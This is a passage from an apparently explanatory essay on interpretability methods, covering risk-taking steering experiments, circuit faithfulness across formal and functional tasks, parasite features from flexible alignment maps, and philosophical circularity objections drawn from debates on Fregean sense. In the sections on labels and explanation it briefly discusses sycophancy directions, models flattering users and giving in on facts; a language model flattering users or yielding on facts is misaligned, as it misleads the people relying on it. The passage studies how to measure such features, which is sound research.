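They measured behaviour with two gambling tasks. In one, the model decides how many cards to turn over when some of them cause losses, and in the other it decides how far to pump up a balloon that may burst. They measured self-report with a general personality questionnaire and another about willingness to do risky things. The experiment used four models with seven or eight billion parameters and nine ways of constructing a steering direction, which fall into four families:

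- **Task instructions:** directions from prompts that tell the model to take or avoid risks in a particular task.
- **Own choices:** directions from the difference between situations in which the model chose more and less risk.
- **Risk dispositions:** directions from descriptions of risk-taking people that do not mention the tasks.
- **Personality profiles:** directions from broad traits, such as being outgoing, that do not mention risk.

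The table gives the median effects, measured in standard deviations of the effects of random directions. Kocielnik and colleagues counted an effect as real only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average for random directions, in the intended direction.

| Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
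| Own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk dispositions | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions derived from descriptions of people had a real effect on self-report in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and task, but never on behaviour. Directions derived from the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 combinations and had only weak, inconsistent effects on self-report.

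Directions derived from task instructions appeared to change both, but much of their effect on behaviour came from cues about quantity. One instruction was to flip as many cards as possible, so the direction could have represented large numbers as well as risk. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for such shortcuts and removed them from the steering directions. The task-instruction directions then kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, and the remaining effect was not clearly different from that of random directions at any strength. Directions derived from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect.

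A direction derived from the model's choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so it does not represent a general willingness to take risks. The models may have separate features for each game and no general variable for risky behaviour, so these results do not mean that they have one feature for reported risk and another for actual risk.

Different directions also seem to rely on shared processing in later layers. Steering with the two families of behavioural directions kept 92% of its effect after their shared components were subtracted. Removing each family's directions from the activations at every layer reduced the other's effect to 61% for task instructions and 40% for own choices. However, this removal can also disrupt other processes that the model needs in order to answer.

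Kocielnik and colleagues combined directions to make reported and actual risk-taking move either together or opposite ways. A single variable with monotone effects on both could produce only one of these patterns.

### Keeping one mechanism and disabling the rest

An experimenter can preserve one mechanism and disable everything else, instead of altering one feature and leaving the rest of the network alone. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) used this approach to compare two broad kinds of ability. Formal tasks test the form of language, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". Functional tasks test what people use language for, such as recalling facts, reasoning or keeping track of objects. Some neuroscientists think the human brain handles the two kinds in separate regions.

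In five models, Hanna and colleagues looked for the circuit behind each of ten tasks, a small set of connections that is enough to perform it. To test a circuit, they ran the model on a normal input but gave every connection outside the circuit its activations from a corrupted input, such as "The key on the cabinet". The measure of success is

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score on the corrupted input) / (normal score − score on the corrupted input).

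In an invented example, the score is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones. If the score is 0.80 normally, −0.60 on the corrupted input and 0.66 with only the circuit intact, the circuit recovers 1.26 of the 1.40 drop, which is a faithfulness of 0.90. The circuits chosen were the smallest that could be found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. The average circuit for a task contained between 0.7% and 3% of a model's connections.

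They first compared circuits by overlap, dividing the number of connections that two circuits shared by the number that appeared in either. The median overlap was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks and 0.11 for mixed pairs. Naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital, which are almost the same task, had an overlap of 0.43. Measured this way, the circuits for formal tasks were only slightly more similar to each other than to those for functional tasks.

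Hanna and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other tasks. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between the two groups, depending on which kind of circuit they kept. When they grouped tasks by which circuits performed them best, the formal tasks formed a separate cluster. The models therefore show some separation between formal and functional abilities, although a circuit for one formal task typically recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another.

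Overlap and faithfulness give different answers partly because overlap counts every connection equally, whereas faithfulness depends more on the connections that most affect the task. Hanna and colleagues prefer faithfulness for this reason. But a circuit for one task may fail at a second because it lacks a single essential connection, even if the circuits for the two tasks share almost all their other connections.

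## The circularity problem and the ways out of it

Every test of distinctness requires the experimenter to make decisions before measuring anything. To steer a model towards flattery, for example, the experimenter must decide which replies are flattering, which activations count as the same feature in different prompts, and which answers are mistakes. If these decisions depend on the distinction being tested, a positive result may only reflect what the experimenter assumed.

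This charge of circularity combines four objections, about sameness, labels, interpretation and explanation. They need to be considered separately because resolving one often does nothing to resolve the others.

### Sameness: which uses belong together?

To apply the attitude criterion to our own uses of "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", we usually imagine someone who lived before astronomers discovered that both are Venus. That person hears different sounds and reads different marks from ours. Philosophers call each particular utterance or inscription a token, and Speaks argues that the criterion needs a relation R to connect that person's tokens with ours. It then becomes:

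Tokens s₁ and s₂ differ in sense if and only if R connects them to tokens s₁* and s₂* such that an ideal subject considers s₁* and s₂* and is unsure whether they have the same truth value.

He then poses a dilemma. If R connects only tokens with the same sense, we can't apply the criterion without another rule for when tokens share a sense, which is half of what the criterion was meant to provide. If R can connect tokens with different senses, Speaks thinks it would do so for every token, and would connect each one to at least two others that differ in sense from each other. He also assumes that R is transitive, so that if it connects x to y and y to z, it connects x to z. A contradiction follows in four steps:

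1. Take any token s₁. R connects it to two tokens, s₂ and s₃, that differ in sense from each other.
2. Because s₂ and s₃ differ in sense, the criterion implies that R connects them to tokens s₄ and s₅ about which an ideal subject is unsure.
3. Because R is transitive, it also connects s₁ to both s₄ and s₅.
4. By the criterion, s₁ therefore differs in sense from itself.

For example, suppose R connects tokens with the same spelling, and Paul says "Paderewski had musical talent". Peter, who thinks there are two Paderewskis, accepts one token of that sentence and rejects another. Both have the same spelling as Paul's remark, so Paul's remark would differ in sense from itself.

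Applying the criterion to sentence types instead of tokens doesn't help. Some words are ambiguous, so we would need a rule other than spelling to sort tokens into types, and the same dilemma applies to that rule. If we instead imagined an ideal subject considering our own tokens in some other possible situation, we would have to consider only situations in which the same sound keeps its sense, because it could have had another meaning.

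Speaks also looks for an independent rule for sameness of sense. One candidate is that my words have the same sense as yours if I could use mine to truly report what you said. But Paul can truly report Peter's remarks about the pianist and about the politician, using "Paderewski" in his ordinary way both times. Some of Paul's uses would then have to differ in sense, and a similar case can be made up for almost any name. Another candidate is that a speaker's word has the same sense as someone else's if the speaker intends it to. This fails because a speaker can intend to match two people who, unknown to him, use the word in different senses.

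A version of this dilemma arises in experiments on networks. To compare a model's behaviour across prompts, the experimenter must first say which activations count as the same feature. Suppose two activations count as the same feature if the same unit is active, and one unit responds to both cats and cars. With that unit active, the model may answer yes to "Is it alive?" in a prompt about a cat and no in a prompt about a car. If we took different answers to show different features, we would have to conclude that the unit's feature is distinct from itself.

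The transfer ratio has a similar problem. Its ceiling comes from rewording a question without changing the concept, and the experimenter has to judge which rewordings leave the concept unchanged. Someone who considered "Phosphorus" a mere rewording of "Hesperus" would use the result for Phosphorus as the ceiling, so they would never find a gap.

### Labels: whose distinction is it?

Researchers also choose the categories they test for. Suppose the only thing a network records about a compliment is whether it concerns a person or the person's work. An experimenter collects 100 flattering compliments, 80 of them about people, and 100 sincere ones, 80 of them about work. A probe trained to tell flattering compliments from sincere ones can reach 80% accuracy by detecting what each compliment is about, and the experimenter may conclude that the network has a feature for flattery.

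If half the compliments in each group concern work, the probe's accuracy falls to 50%. The experimenter may conclude that the network treats all compliments alike, which is also wrong. The network divides them into two kinds, but neither experiment tested for that division.

Separating inputs have the same limitation. A true claim that the user rejects separates truth from the user's opinion because we already classify claims in those two ways. But labels cannot guarantee a positive result. If a network's activations contain no information about flattery, a probe for it will fail on fresh examples that are balanced for everything the activations do encode. Relying on our own labels therefore limits which distinctions a careful test can find more than it creates false ones.

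### Interpretation: belief and meaning together

Philosophers of language faced a related problem when they asked how to interpret a stranger from scratch. W. V. Quine did early work on this in 1960, and Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed a programme called radical interpretation in the 1970s. As Chalmers explains, Lewis imagined that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and have to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings, while Davidson's interpreter can use only behaviour as evidence.

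The interpreter must work out beliefs and meanings together, because whether Karl accepts a sentence depends on both. In an invented example, an experimenter trains a model on the claim that gorse is toxic to goats, then asks it about gorse and furze, two names for the same shrub. The table gives the number of "yes" answers to ten versions of each question.

| Question | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|
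| Is gorse toxic to goats? | 10 |
| Is furze toxic to goats? | 1 |
| Is furze the same plant as gorse? | 9 |
| Is furze a spiny shrub with yellow flowers? | 10 |

Perhaps the model has one concept and usually fails to retrieve the new fact when the question says "furze". It then made ten errors: the nine "no" answers about furze's toxicity and the one "no" about whether the plants are the same. Or perhaps the model has two concepts, for what it believes are two different plants, and repeats a dictionary entry when someone asks whether they are the same. It then also made ten errors, which are the nine "yes" answers to that question and the one "yes" about furze's toxicity.

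Another interpretation, with only two errors, is that the model has two concepts and uses "the same plant" to mean "a closely related plant". If we always minimised errors, we would choose this interpretation, but it fits well because it gives an ordinary phrase an unusual meaning. Asking whether gorse and furze are one species would help only if the model uses "species" as we do. Examining the activations would also help, but someone would have to say what they represent, which raises the problem of labels again.

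### Explanation: features defined by what they explain

If researchers calculate a sycophancy direction from sycophantic replies, saying that the model flattered a user because that direction was active explains little. It is like saying that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The explanation is better if the direction also predicts something that wasn't used to define it. In Gemma, for example, a direction calculated from giving in on facts also changed how often the model gave in on opinions.

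Critics of neuropsychology have raised a similar objection to double dissociations. Few patients have lost exactly one ability, and researchers' judgements of which cases are pure depend partly on which modules they expect to find. When a case turns out to be mixed, a defender of the theory can always look for a purer one.

Juola and Plunkett (2022), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, describe apparent double dissociations in a neural network with a single mechanism and attribute them to the tails of the bell curve of the network's performance. Suppose we damage 1,000 copies of a network at random, and the scores on two tasks vary independently, each following a bell curve. About 2.3% of the copies will score more than two standard deviations below average on the first task, and half of those will score above average on the second. That gives about 11 copies with a selective loss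 on the first task and, by the same reasoning, about 11 with the reverse. Someone who reported only those 22 would have a double dissociation. The same can happen when researchers try hundreds of steering directions and report the two most selective.

Modules can also exist without producing the expected pattern. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations will typically not reveal a modular system's modules.

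Defenders reply that a double dissociation was only ever meant as evidence for separate modules, not proof, and that it counts as evidence if separate modules explain it better than the alternatives do. This is reasonable, but it requires us to know what the alternatives are, and there may be very many.

### How many descriptions fit one network?

Even network B, which stores p and q separately and outputs f = p and g = q, fits descriptions with one, two or three features. We can describe it with the single variable n = p + 2q, which takes four values and determines both outputs. We can also describe it with the two variables p and q, or with a dictionary of three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), at most one of which is active on any input.

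All three descriptions reproduce B's stored values exactly. The three-entry dictionary uses an average of 0.75 entries per input, compared with 1 for the dictionary containing only (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a method that rewards sparsity would choose the three-entry dictionary. Interchanging p alone favours the two-entry dictionary, because only in that description does this change a single variable.

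The choice is much wider if researchers can describe the activations in any way they like. An alignment map rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which the researcher then exchanges between runs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without restrictions on these maps, any algorithm matches any network that meets five conditions:

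- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The result is possible because a sufficiently complicated map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. Each layer's activations identify the input, so the map can assign to every intervention activations that produce the output the algorithm would give. The last condition still rules out some matches. For example, Network C cannot match an algorithm that outputs p and q separately, because the network's outputs differ from the algorithm's even without an intervention.

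In practice, very flexible maps can also match algorithms to networks that do not solve the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues gave language models stories in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and asked them to name the recipient. Their algorithm had a variable for the order of the names. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in untrained models with random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

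Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many competing explanations without such flexible maps. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for this checks whether either input is 1 and whether both are. Another checks whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is. The two algorithms use different intermediate concepts but always give the same final answer.

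The network was small enough for an exhaustive search of its circuits, which yielded 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, there were 535.8 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms yielded 159 perfect ways to map these onto the network, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two to five units. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. These networks were tiny compared with language models, but Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

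### Claiming only difference

One response is to stop trying to say when two concepts are the same. Gareth Evans's test needs only the claim that conflicting attitudes show that two concepts are different. Speaks argues that this still requires R, because we can't learn anything about our own words from doubts about someone else's unless the two sets of words have the same senses.

He then considers a version without R, which applies only to the particular tokens that an ideal subject considers. Such a subject must be unable to doubt that two sentences with the same sense have the same truth value, and probably nobody has ever met that standard. A looser standard makes the test circular again. Suppose Hammurabi is unsure whether "Hesperus is Hesperus" and "Hesperus is Phosphorus" have the same truth value. A Millian can say that the sentences have the same sense and that Hammurabi is therefore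 not ideal. We could answer the Millian only if we already knew that the senses differ.

Susanna Schellenberg suggested asking what people are rationally committed to, instead of what an ideal subject would do. Speaks compares someone who doubts that Hesperus is Phosphorus with someone who accepts that Secretariat is a horse but doubts that he is a steed. Neither person has to be irrational in any ordinary way. To say that only the second violates a rational commitment, we must assume that "horse" and "steed" share a sense and that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" don't. Speaks concludes that Fregeans need to say directly what senses are.

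An experimenter can more easily claim only difference when testing a network, because they can repeat exactly the same prompts with the same weights. If two prompts give different outputs, their activations differed, whether or not the model is an ideal subject. That conclusion needs no rule for sameness, so it avoids the circularity for those two prompts. But the difference may come from the prompts' wording, so it doesn't show which concepts the model has, and any claim about other prompts needs a rule for sameness again.

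### Restricting the maps in advance

Researchers can specify what counts as a feature before the experiment, for example a direction that a rotation of the activation space can isolate. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes a similar approach and defines implementation relative to a chosen class of maps. Allowing only linear maps or rotations excludes the most contrived matches, but it assumes that the network represents concepts linearly.

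Even linear maps can create a feature the network does not use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1). The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Its value is g, and n is the value of an ordinary component that makes the model write "is" when negative and "are" when positive. A researcher describes these two numbers with the coordinates z₁ = n + 2g and z₂ = n − 2g, then copies z₁ from a sentence about a woman into one about a man. The values are invented.

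| Run | g | n | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| "The woman" | 1 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| "The man", with z₁ from "the woman" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The verb becomes plural, as if the model made verbs plural after feminine subjects, although the model doesn't use g. Moving z₁ changes n because the map links them. With the coordinates n + g and n − g, which amount to a rotation and a rescaling, n would reach only 0, the boundary between the singular and plural verbs. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that, under stricter conditions, rotations can also produce such "parasite features".

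They also found them in real models. In Pythia-1B, a map slightly more flexible than a rotation made the subject's gender influence whether the verb was singular or plural, even in sentences not used to train the map. A more plausible example came from Llama-3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Researchers had proposed that such a model has a variable for whether to carry a one. The more flexible map found this variable, though rotations had not.

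Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two dimensions that contained this apparent variable to check whether the model needed it. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of dimensions. The small drop is strong evidence that the model does not rely on these dimensions, but it is not conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. With similar maps, they could also use the carry information to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would do.

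Restricting the maps therefore removes some of the competing descriptions but leaves the circularity in the labels. The researchers chose to connect gender with plural verbs, and the search found a way to do it. Comparing this with ordinary subject-verb agreement helped to expose the problem. In ordinary agreement, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects was not orthogonal to the one that changed the verb, whereas in the parasitic cases the two directions were orthogonal.

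### Predicting new behaviour

A feature that predicts behaviour outside the experiment is less likely to be a product of the method. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that unrestricted maps let any network implement any algorithm, but argues that such an implementation may explain little. A good explanation should also help predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. For example, if a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces because she understands sameness in general, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows that point up or down.

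Some contrived matches fail when tested on fresh examples. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, their non-linear map no longer worked well. But the false gender feature in Pythia worked on new sentences of the same kind, so fresh examples are not always enough. The test should involve a different behaviour, or a change whose effect the competing hypotheses predict differently.

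In the gorse and furze example, the interpretation that counts only two of the model's answers as errors predicts that the model will also call raspberries and blackberries the same plant. The interpretation that the model has one concept but retrieves facts about it poorly predicts that mentioning gorse in the prompt, without saying that it is furze, will make the model answer "yes" more often when asked whether furze is toxic. New results could therefore support an interpretation that counts more of the original answers as errors.

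Prediction also gives us a reason to treat some answers as errors. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, a part of a system represents a property only if the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can sometimes misrepresent the property. If we add an exception to our hypothesis for every odd answer, no answer will count as a misrepresentation. A simpler hypothesis that allows a few errors may predict new cases better.

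Testing new predictions breaks the explanation circle, because the feature has to explain behaviour that did not define it. It also helps with the interpretation circle, although the new answers need interpreting too. The label circle remains if the researcher uses the same categories both to choose the predictions and to score the results.

### Agreement between methods with different labels

We can reduce the circularity that comes from the labels by comparing methods that don't share a source of labels. An experimenter could measure belief transfer, compare surprisal on stories, and look for matching entries in a dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learned without labels. Méloux and colleagues likewise see promise in requiring explanations to satisfy several complementary criteria.

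Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they share a hidden assumption. If one language model writes the examples of flattery, judges the replies and names the dictionary entries, all the results may reflect what that model labels as flattery. The methods may also agree because they all respond to the same incidental wording.

Searching a large dictionary can produce agreement by chance as well. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 entries and an unrelated entry has an even chance of matching the label on each example. The chance that it matches on all of ten examples is 1/1,024, so about 16 unrelated entries will match perfectly. Each of those has only a 1/1,024 chance of matching on ten fresh examples. The experimenter should therefore choose the entry using one set of examples and test it on another.

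Even genuine agreement covers only the distinctions that the researcher thought to compare. The researcher still chooses which dictionary entry to compare with the concept of flattery, and may never ask how the network itself divides compliments.

### Networks with planted features

Researchers can check a test on networks for which they already know the right answer. They can set the weights by hand, as in networks A, B and C, or give a trained model an extra neuron with no outgoing connections. The test should report two features in a network built with two, and should not report that the model uses the extra neuron.

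Suppose a test indicates two features for 90 of 100 networks that have two and for 20 of 100 networks that have one. A result of two features then multiplies the odds of two by 0.90/0.20, or 4.5. If one and two features were equally likely beforehand, the probability of two rises from 50% to about 82%. Researchers calculate the error rates using the number of features they built into each network, so this check breaks the sameness, label and explanation circles for those networks.

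Researchers who train a network on a known task still don't know its internal features, as they would if they had planted them. Méloux and colleagues knew that their networks computed XOR, but not which intermediate steps they used. Mueller and colleagues knew which concepts were in their sentences, but not how the language models represented them. Networks with random weights are useful negative controls because they have not learned an algorithm, and the non-linear maps failed that control.

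Applying the error rates to an ordinary language model assumes that it resembles the planted networks. If builders plant only clean directions for familiar human concepts, they learn only how well the test detects such directions. They need a variety of planted networks, including some with overlapping directions, redundant copies and distinctions that have no everyday name. Planted features also don't directly show how we should interpret a language model's beliefs.

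### Making the verdict relative

Finally, researchers can stop assuming that a network has one correct number of features and state what their count is relative to. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) counts an interpretation as faithful within a tolerance η if its output differs from the original circuit's by less than η. By this definition every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one, so researchers also need to say what they want the interpretation for.

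If swapping two components changes the output by 0.1, they count as one feature with a tolerance of 0.2 and as two with a tolerance of 0.05, and these verdicts do not conflict. Similarly, it is consistent to count one feature in network C because its outputs depend on p and q in the same way, and to count two because someone could retrain its last step to distinguish them.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if the purpose is to predict or control behaviour. They compare this with classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If a developer wants to reduce agreement with false claims, that purpose already determines much of the test. The intervention has to reduce such agreement on a stated set of conversations without reducing agreement with true claims by more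 than a stated amount.

A relative verdict settles by stipulation whether two features are the same, and descriptions of one network then conflict only if they use the same tasks, maps and tolerance. But the choice of tasks still depends on human labels, and judging whether an answer is an error still requires interpretation. The choice of tasks can also decide the result, because even network B appears to have one feature if no test input separates the two. Researchers should therefore fix the tasks and the tolerance in advance.
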